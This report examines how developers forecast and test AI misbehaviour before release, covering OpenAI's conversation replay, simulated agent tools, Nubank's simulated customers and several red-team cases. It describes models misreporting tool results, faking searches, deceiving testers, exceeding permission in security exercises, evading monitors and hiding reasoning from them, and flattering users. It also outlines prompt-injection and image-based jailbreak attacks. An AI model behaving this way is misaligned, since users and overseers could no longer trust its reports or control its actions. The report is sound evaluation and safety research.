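The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging self-harm, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished a task when it had not.

The researchers compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. The first was based on "challenging prompts", messages that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used in its release decisions. The second was that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one.

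In 13 cases, a kind of harmful content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). In five cases the replay was right and the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If each method had been equally likely to be the right one in each of those five cases, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of the same method being right in all five.

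Three of the five concerned extremist content. The challenging prompts had drawn no extremist content from any of the models, so they gave a prediction of no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. The replay gave the right direction all three times, but sometimes on very little evidence. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the estimated rate rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 answers, or about one more flagged answer per 170,000.

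For smaller changes, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 8 of 14 cases and the challenging prompts did so in 9 of 14, little better than a coin toss. Small changes matter less, but a developer can't know before release which changes will be large, and so can't assume that a given forecast has a 92% chance of getting the direction right.

The replay also forecasts actual rates. OpenAI reports a median error of about 1.5-fold, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table gives some forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

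| | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misreporting or inventing tool results** | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| **Helping with violent crime** | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| **Asking for needless confirmation** | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| **Harassment** | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| **Presenting made-up facts as true** | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| **Calculator hacking** | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

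The first row best supports the method. GPT-5.4 misreported tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, and replaying past conversations predicted this rise almost exactly. A developer who saw such a prediction could try to fix the problem before release.

### What the forecasts got wrong

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The forecast was also below GPT-5.2's real rate, suggesting a fall, but calculator hacking became three times as common.

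The replay also did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. Its forecasts scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. If neither forecast were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the result provides no evidence that the replay was better overall.

The score gives more weight to common behaviours. The replay's gain on misreported tool results and its loss on made-up facts almost cancelled out, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking. But the result doesn't depend only on the choice of score. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, the median error is about 1.5-fold for both the replay and GPT-5.2's old rates, but the worst error is 21-fold for the replay and about fivefold for the old rates.

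Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the replay came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight. This comparison favours the replay, because using the old rate as a forecast assumes no change, which is bound to do badly on a list of things that changed. However, developers mainly want a forecast to predict new problems, which the old rates can never do. The replay predicted a new problem involving tool results but missed another involving calculator hacking.

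There is less evidence on how well the audit detects new kinds of misbehaviour. When the researchers ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it detected calculator hacking, a fairly common misbehaviour that the model had introduced. However, they already knew about calculator hacking by then, and it was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in that period.

Before checking GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of answers. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in this sample, and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But this assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that appears ten or more times, and its one success in detecting a known behaviour is weak support for that assumption.

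### Registered before release, updated after it

OpenAI's shorter account describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as "pre-registered", which is true only with a qualification given in the full paper. The researchers filed their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April. They say nobody on the team looked at the results until the following day.

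The April predictions were therefore made without knowledge of the results, which protects against the most obvious kind of cheating. But OpenAI did not have these predictions when it released the model. After seeing the results, the researchers also found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler forecasts, both of which had made the replay look better than it was. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and had miscalculated the estimates from the challenging prompts.

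The table gives the p-value for each version. A low value is evidence that the replay was better, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

| | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Filed before release (6 March)** | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| **Updated after release (20 April)** | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| **Corrected after seeing the results** | 0.66 | 0.047 |

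The first row is closest to what a developer would have when deciding on a release, and neither of its results passes the usual test. With the corrected figures, the replay narrowly outperforms the challenging prompts, but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. They deserve some credit for publishing all three versions, since the final one is less flattering than the one they registered in April.

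### A faulty copy or different users

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because people's conversations change after release. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations once these were available. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (A / B) × (B / real rate)

Here A is the forecast, the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's old conversations in simulation, and B is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages from its own conversations in the same simulation. The first ratio measures the effect of changed inputs, since only the conversations differ. The second measures how faithful the simulation is, since it compares GPT-5.4's simulated and real answers to the same mix of messages.

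Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, B is 20 and A is 16. The simulation has halved the rate and the older conversations have lowered it by another fifth, so the real rate is 2.5 times the forecast. If A had been 40, the forecast would have been correct, but only because the two errors cancelled out.

For GPT-5.4, the inaccurate simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. The researchers calculate that with a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the simulation was inaccurate mainly because they generated the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed this. If they are right, the method should improve considerably, because engineers can fix a simulation but can't know in advance what users will ask.

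For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it differed between that model and the next. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during this time, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period for this study, but they suggest using only the most recent ones in future.

Changed inputs may not always have such a small effect. The models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were similar products, and people used them in similar ways. If a new model could make telephone calls, the old conversations would contain few requests for calls, so replaying them would reveal little about how the model behaves on the phone. The researchers warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change of this kind.

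### Whether the model can tell

To check whether replayed conversations look like a test to the model, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations and records of agents' work as ordinary use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For tests constructed by people, including mathematics exams, programming tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, the figure was 98.9% to 100%.

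The constructed tests were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests seem to have come from people doing schoolwork or casually trying out what the model could do.

The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", or thinking about how someone will grade or oversee its work. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of the answers in the two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour. The rate in the replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

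In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. In an actual forecast, the earlier answers come from an older model, and the unreleased model might notice that they don't sound like its own. The GPT-5.4 forecasts provide some evidence that this did not matter much. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, about 2.7 of every 100,000 answers included a remark in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 2.2 after release. These figures leave out any cases where the model recognized a test without mentioning it.

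### Simulated tools for coding agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because the replay has to recreate whatever they act on. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to open files, run programs or send requests over a network. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems would solve this problem, but the agent could then leak data or delete something important.

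Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. They had GPT-5.5, then unreleased, write a new final stage for each of about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had done with GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.5 tried to run a command, GPT-5.4 generated a plausible result. To do this, GPT-5.4 could use the record of the original task, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. The original record let it reproduce failures such as a broken connection. This matters because unexpected failures often lead agents to misbehave.

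To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra materials and 49.5% of the time with all of them. A judge that was guessing would pick it 50% of the time.

GPT-5.4 could not tell its own simulations from reality, but a different model or an experienced programmer might do better. The researchers had adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, which made the test harder but also fitted the simulator to this judge. They sampled only from tasks where they had a complete copy of the code, and these may have been easier to simulate than the rest.

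A better check is whether simulated agents misbehave as often as real ones. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as in real use, though OpenAI says the rates were only just within the margin of error. The replay also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be worse than GPT-5.4 on most kinds of misbehaviour, which is useful to know before a company gives a model to its own programmers.

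### Graders and missing conversations

OpenAI developed the method, chose the comparisons and graded the results with its own models. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison consistent, but it can hide errors that occur in both. If the grader misses half of all harassment in both the replay and real use, the forecast can look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true rate. The 1.5-fold error therefore measures how well OpenAI predicted the rates its grader would find after release, which may differ from the actual rates of misbehaviour. To measure how well it predicted the actual rates, people would have to read samples of both the answers the grader passed and those it flagged.

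Some of the graders also depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. For example, they can detect an invented fact if the reasoning shows that the model didn't know the answer. Williams and colleagues warn that future models might reason less clearly or learn to hide their intentions.

The results also leave out a large part of OpenAI's business. The ChatGPT data came only from people who let the company use their conversations to improve its models. The data excluded business accounts, other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, coding agents, conversations with attached files and "temporary chats", which users can choose when they don't want a conversation saved. People may well use temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, so the rates in those chats could be quite different.

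OpenAI also says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and that red-teaming remains necessary for rare and severe failures. It reports using findings from the replays in release decisions, but does not describe a particular decision that they changed.

### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't check these forecasts because the conversations are private. OpenAI therefore tried the method on WildChat, a collection of conversations that users had agreed to make public. These conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and were with much older models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models and compared the results with the rates in actual use.

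The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would behave better. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly which problems are common, but would often be wrong about which model is safer.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a version of the test with five OpenAI models. Errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest when the test covered the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have completed a task. WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

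Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, so the forecasts were only slightly less accurate. The error grew most for answers that concealed the model's uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. The researchers also generated the answers with the safety software that OpenAI uses in its products, and outsiders without that software might get less accurate forecasts.

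WildChat can also be used to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This is surprising because Petri invents dramatic situations, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Both methods might measure some general quality. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another possibility, that Petri's overall scores might depend more on everyday faults, such as agreeing too readily, than on the severe ones it was built to find. If so, the agreement provides little reassurance about rare disasters.

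They acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out this bias.

### Nubank's simulated customers

The Brazilian bank Nubank uses invented customers instead of recorded ones to screen new versions of its customer service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that creates a customer with a writing style and a problem, such as a card that hasn't arrived. The customer responds to whatever the agent says, and the simulator also makes up the results of the agent's tool calls. The test is therefore closed-loop, and can show an agent making a customer's problem worse over several messages. The drawback is that the messages no longer come from real customers.

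The simulated customers wrote more than real ones did. In a whole conversation, 89% of real customers wrote 50 words or fewer, compared with 22% of simulated customers. Seven experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations and correctly identified 84% of the real ones and 70% of the simulated ones.

To test whether the simulation still separated good agents from bad, the researchers compared its scores with real results for four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Alcobaça and colleagues call the 0.74 correlation between the simulated and real scores high. But with only four versions, a random ranking would match the real order at least this closely one time in six.

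Nubank then used the simulator to develop a new agent that could handle more kinds of card requests. In a live A/B test, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old agent. Customer satisfaction, on a scale from −100 to 100, was about 37 points higher. This is good evidence that the new agent was better, but it doesn't show how much the simulator contributed, because the bank did not test an agent the same team developed without it.

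The bank also tested 29 configurations of the agent, mostly based on open-weight models, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The configuration it chose did better than the existing agent at completing conversations, but failed 35.2% of the time when it had to retrieve information, compared with 2.4% for the existing agent. Nubank revised the new agent's instructions to reduce these failures before trying it on customers. In the live test, the share of customers who needed no human help rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

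Finding the weakness beforehand spared real customers from it. But Nubank reports live results only for the agents it selected, so readers can't tell how many good ones it rejected because of the simulator. The simulated tools also never connected to the bank's own systems, so an agent could request a replacement card correctly in every test and still fail in use because the card system was slow or faulty.

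Companies with plenty of past conversations can benefit from using both replay and simulated customers. Replay is better for estimating how often something goes wrong, because it uses the real mix of requests. Simulated customers are better for comparing several designs over a whole conversation, or for testing a new service that has no past conversations.

### Replay in actual releases

Anthropic replayed past prompts to Claude Mythos Preview before letting its own staff work with the model. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a reader's summary of the model's system card, describes a 24-hour review in which a team ran about 12 quick assessments at once. In one, the model answered a week's worth of real prompts from the company's internal coding agents while monitoring software checked its behaviour. A live shadow run on the same amount of work would have taken a week.

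OpenAI applied its own method before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast about the same amount of harmful content overall as with GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and bad responses on mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the rise did not materially change the model's overall risk.

These were the only two changes that passed OpenAI's statistical test. The test was lenient, because it would wrongly flag one in ten unchanged categories on average, and OpenAI did not correct for having tested several categories. It's therefore quite possible that one of the two changes was due to chance.

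To predict these changes, the company compared the forecast with a simulation of GPT-5.5 instead of with GPT-5.5's real rates, so that faults in the simulation would affect both estimates. The earlier results on harassment show why this helps. The simulation put GPT-5.2's rate at 37.6 per 100,000 and GPT-5.4's at 36.5, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both estimates were much too low, but comparing them correctly suggested that the rate would not change much. Comparing the GPT-5.4 estimate with GPT-5.2's real rate would have suggested a fall of a third.

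To check the simulation itself, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and found a median error of 1.2-fold. This is encouraging, but it measures only the simulation's faithfulness, not the effect of users changing their habits. OpenAI did not do the more important check, which was to compare the forecasts it had published before GPT-5.5's release with the real rates. It had since changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. OpenAI says it will prioritize such comparisons in future.

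Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, welcomed the greater attention to ordinary use in *GPT-5.6*. He cares little whether a determined user can trick a model into making a hateful statement, so long as such statements are rare in practice. That standard is sensible for offensive language, where the harm depends largely on how often it happens, but it would be a poor way to judge help with a biological weapon, because one success could be enough.

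OpenAI also replayed agents' work for its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The obvious explanation is that Astra behaves better, and OpenAI's other tests of its behaviour also suggested this. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. If the monitors in the simulation relied on the chain of thought, some of the fall in flags may have come from misbehaviour they failed to detect.

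## What red teams found and missed before particular releases

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can count how often testers find it. Nobody knows how many flaws a model has before a real release, so the best substitute is to compare what the testers reported with what the developer changed and what problems users later found. Developers seldom publish all three.

### Microsoft's hundred products

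Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations on over 100 of the company's products between 2021 and October 2024. Some products were models that customers reach over the internet, and others were complete applications, such as assistants built into office software. The red team only looks for problems, and each product's staff have to fix them.

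The team starts each operation with a harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Suppose the product is an assistant that summarises email, and the harm is a user clicking on a malicious link. A scammer could hide an instruction in a message, and the assistant might follow it because language models have trouble distinguishing their user's instructions from the text they process. Knowing what the model can do also saves effort. A large model may follow encoded instructions, but there is little point in trying them on a small model that can't decode them.

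In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when testers laid malicious instructions over a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues blame this on insufficient safety training.

Another operation found a flaw outside the model. A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, common open-source software. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to make the service send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. A tester who only chatted with the model would never have found this flaw, which supports the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues that most red-teaming covers only models.

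The main lesson from Bullwinkel and colleagues is that simple attacks on a whole system often work as well as, or better than, mathematically optimised attacks on a model. They wrote an open-source program, PyRIT, to try many attacks quickly and estimate how often each one works. They still want people to judge answers about medicine or weapons, adapt tests to other cultures, and decide whether a reply to someone in distress is harmful. They also distinguish red-teaming, which can discover new harms, from benchmarking, which compares models on harms already defined. To explore persuasion, for example, the team connected a model to speech software and showed that the combined system could conduct a spoken scam from start to finish.

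In some of this work the team imitated ordinary users rather than adversaries, which is not red-teaming in the strict sense. In one operation, testers asked an image generator for people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning their sex, generated 50 images for each prompt, and labelled the results by hand. The team had a good reason to do this, since harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who didn't ask for it than when it reaches someone who worked to get it.

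The paper describes five cases in detail, chosen to illustrate its lessons. It doesn't report how many flaws the team found in total, how long the operations took, or what users discovered after release. It is therefore good evidence of the kinds of flaws red teams find, but not of what share of all flaws they find.

### Two models that testing held back

In 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4 to test. Apollo staged situations in which deceiving people would help the model reach a goal. It found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to release this version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in May in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It linked much of the behaviour to the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it had since reduced. Anthropic released a later version of Opus 4 that month.

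This was red-teaming in the strict sense, because Apollo built the situations to bring out a failure. The testers had access early enough for Anthropic to change the model, but their advice applied only to the version they had tested. Finding out whether the changes had worked required testing the new version.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of results from its own tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking first. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

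Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off with the new model, which was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A model that keeps going is more useful, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

News accounts of the decision rely on a report in the *Wall Street Journal* and give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. The accounts describe internal alignment tests, not attempts by people or programs to break the model, so this was probably not red-teaming in the strict sense. Nobody can check whether OpenAI was right, because there is no record of how an unreleased model would have behaved with users.

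OpenAI planned to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. The next Astra it released was GPT-6.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Inaccurate reporting had helped hold back GPT-6.1, so OpenAI had apparently not eliminated the problem.

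Before release, OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted what they would refuse when a request was high-risk. Mowshowitz says this partly solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so he expects test results to become more misleading and considers an unchanged score a sign of decline. His worry is reasonable, although recognising a test does not change every model's behaviour.

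### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it and the UK's AISI tested whether the model would stay within the limits of a security exercise. OpenAI recreated the situation in which its agents had attacked the Hugging Face platform in July. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, a Russian news report, says that Astra never exceeded its permission in this test, even without its usual safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permission 48% of the time.

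AISI gave the models a security task in a simulation and recorded whether they attacked software outside the task's scope. It was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The simulation had no internet connection, and AISI had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra proposed an attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts.

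| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: exceeded its permission** | 0% | 48% | not given |
| **AISI: completed an attack outside the scope** | 29.2% | 6.3% | 0% |

Astra was much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but much more dangerous in AISI's. This may be because OpenAI trained Astra to avoid a repeat of the July incident. If so, a score of zero on a re-enactment would show that Astra had learned to avoid that particular failure, but not how it would behave in a different situation. AISI says that past incidents are useful for designing tests, but that testers also need to spot failures that no earlier model has shown. It calls this an urgent and unsolved problem.

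The AISI percentages match 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, in 48 runs each. If those counts are right, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so Astra really was more likely than Sol to attack in this simulation. But by the rule of three, GPT-5.5 could still have a true rate of about 6%, the same as Sol's.

Some of the test conditions make the 29.2% hard to apply to ordinary use. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person would presumably have said no, so the rate may be too high for an agent with an attentive supervisor. It may be more realistic for an agent that works overnight with nobody to answer its questions.

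AISI also tried clearer instructions, which limited the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't be the only cause of these attacks. AISI considers the test's main limitation that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. AISI concludes only that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

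AISI's test counts as red-teaming if the term covers searching for situations, as well as prompts, that make a model fail. OpenAI also did the more familiar kind of red-teaming, retesting Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and running new automated attacks on it.

OpenAI's tests of Astra's hacking skills had the clearest effect on the release. The company reports that in one test, the model broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Such results led OpenAI to rate Astra a critical cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level, and to require stronger safeguards. It also limited access to the most advanced hacking functions.

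There is less sign that AISI's findings changed anything before the release. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving independent findings out of its launch announcement, although OpenAI's system card described them. Socket benefits from attention to supply-chain attacks because it sells protection against them, but readers can check this criticism against OpenAI's documents. AISI published its account on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began.

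In a newer test, AISI asked models to attack a simulated company network, so the results show what the models can do, not whether they obey limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

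AISI cautioned that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that the network had no human defenders, and that a misconfigured router let the models skip part of the intended route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

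OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model flattered its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI tested the new version's skills and behaviour on fixed sets of questions, and its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check", and a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test. OpenAI used red-teaming for its most capable new models and for risky new kinds of product, so it may not have red-teamed a routine update to a model almost a year old.

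The fixed tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured flattery. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the new version.

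OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see a problem. Besides praising people, the model was confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

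A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Users were in effect reporting whether they liked the answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI had also started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training, so it was judging the model partly by the same signal that had helped make it flattering.

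Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give the automated tests and the A/B test more weight than the testers' vibe checks. That mistake is easier to see in hindsight. If the testers felt uneasy about most updates, their unease would have been weak evidence of a problem, and OpenAI does not report how often they had worried about an update that turned out well. But the company could have asked them what was bothering them and written a test for it, and postponing the update for a week would have done little harm.

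OpenAI has since promised that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release, even if the only evidence is the testers' judgment and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding tests for flattery to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

The checks OpenAI describes for this update were not adversarial, so the case is little evidence of how often red teams miss flaws. A red team might well have caught this one, because the model flattered people in ordinary conversations, and in the experiments with planted flaws an automated agent reliably detected flattery just by chatting.

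### Holes in ChatGPT Agent

A red team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that earlier checks had missed, but only after the product was in use. ChatGPT Agent can operate a computer and visit websites on a user's behalf. In July 2025, CAISI received early access and used it to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

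CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit these two flaws, because other protections blocked the attack. The team later found that an attacker could get past those protections by also hijacking the agent, or planting instructions in something it reads. The combined attack succeeded about half the time.

This was red-teaming in the strict sense, done by outside experts who had time to return to an unpromising result. OpenAI says the partnership allowed it to fix vulnerabilities quickly. But the product was already public, so its users were exposed to the vulnerabilities until OpenAI fixed them.

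### Scale's comparison of six models

Scale, a company that tests AI models for clients including leading AI laboratories, published *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) in November 2026. The study tested whether six models would help with hacking. In September, Scale gave them 1,849 human-written prompts, which covered eight kinds of attack and used 20 tactics for persuading a model to help. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was intended for attack and specific enough to act on.

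The worst model, which had open weights, produced violations on 44% of the prompts (about 810). Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the two best were under 1%. Scale sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in showing that models need it. It also has clients that develop closed models, which did well in the comparison.

Despite the study's title, this part of the work was closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming in the strict sense, because each prompt was a single message and nobody changed tactics after a refusal. A patient attacker would probably do better, especially against the closed models. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, then having security experts judge whether the results are dangerous. They do not report that any developer changed a model because of these figures.

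Their scoring rules are useful regardless of who profits from them. Graders first judge the request without seeing the answer, because a harmless answer can make the request look innocent. They then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. A working tool for finding weaknesses is rated a medium-level problem if the user asked how to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. A model can also fail by refusing a legitimate request, which matters in cybersecurity because most people asking for help are trying to protect something.

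### Evidence or reassurance

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent cases and research and found no agreement about what red-teaming was or what part it should play in regulation. They accept that companies may use it effectively internally, but say that presenting it as an answer to every possible risk comes close to "security theater", a display of caution that does little to make anyone safer.

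Practitioners concede many of the weaknesses. *Red-teaming*, an essay by one of them, says that two exercises on the same model may differ completely in scope, access and length, so their results can't be compared. With a fixed number of days, a team also has to choose between depth and breadth. It might learn exactly how a model helps with one kind of attack and nothing about the others, or sample them all and understand none well. The essay still calls red-teaming essential because it reveals some unknown dangers, which developers can then guard against.

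Critics of red-teaming accept that it finds flaws but doubt its value as proof of safety, and practitioners largely agree with them. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They aim to make a successful attack cost the attacker more than it is worth, and they favour repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used for its Phi-3 models.

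A red team can show how much effort an attack takes by timing its testers, as AISI does, which is more informative than reporting only whether they succeeded. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different harmful requests, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. That increase is evidence that safeguards improved, which a developer's announcement that it had red-teamed its model would not provide. Several hours is still not long for a determined criminal, and once someone posts a universal jailbreak online, other people can use it without repeating the work.

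The cases above also differ in how much outsiders can learn from them. AISI published failure rates for Astra and described conditions that might have distorted them, so readers can debate how to interpret the figures. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has only the company's word that the model fell short. That claim is still credible, because shelving a flagship product is expensive. A company that said its model had passed undisclosed tests would deserve less trust, because it would benefit from the claim.

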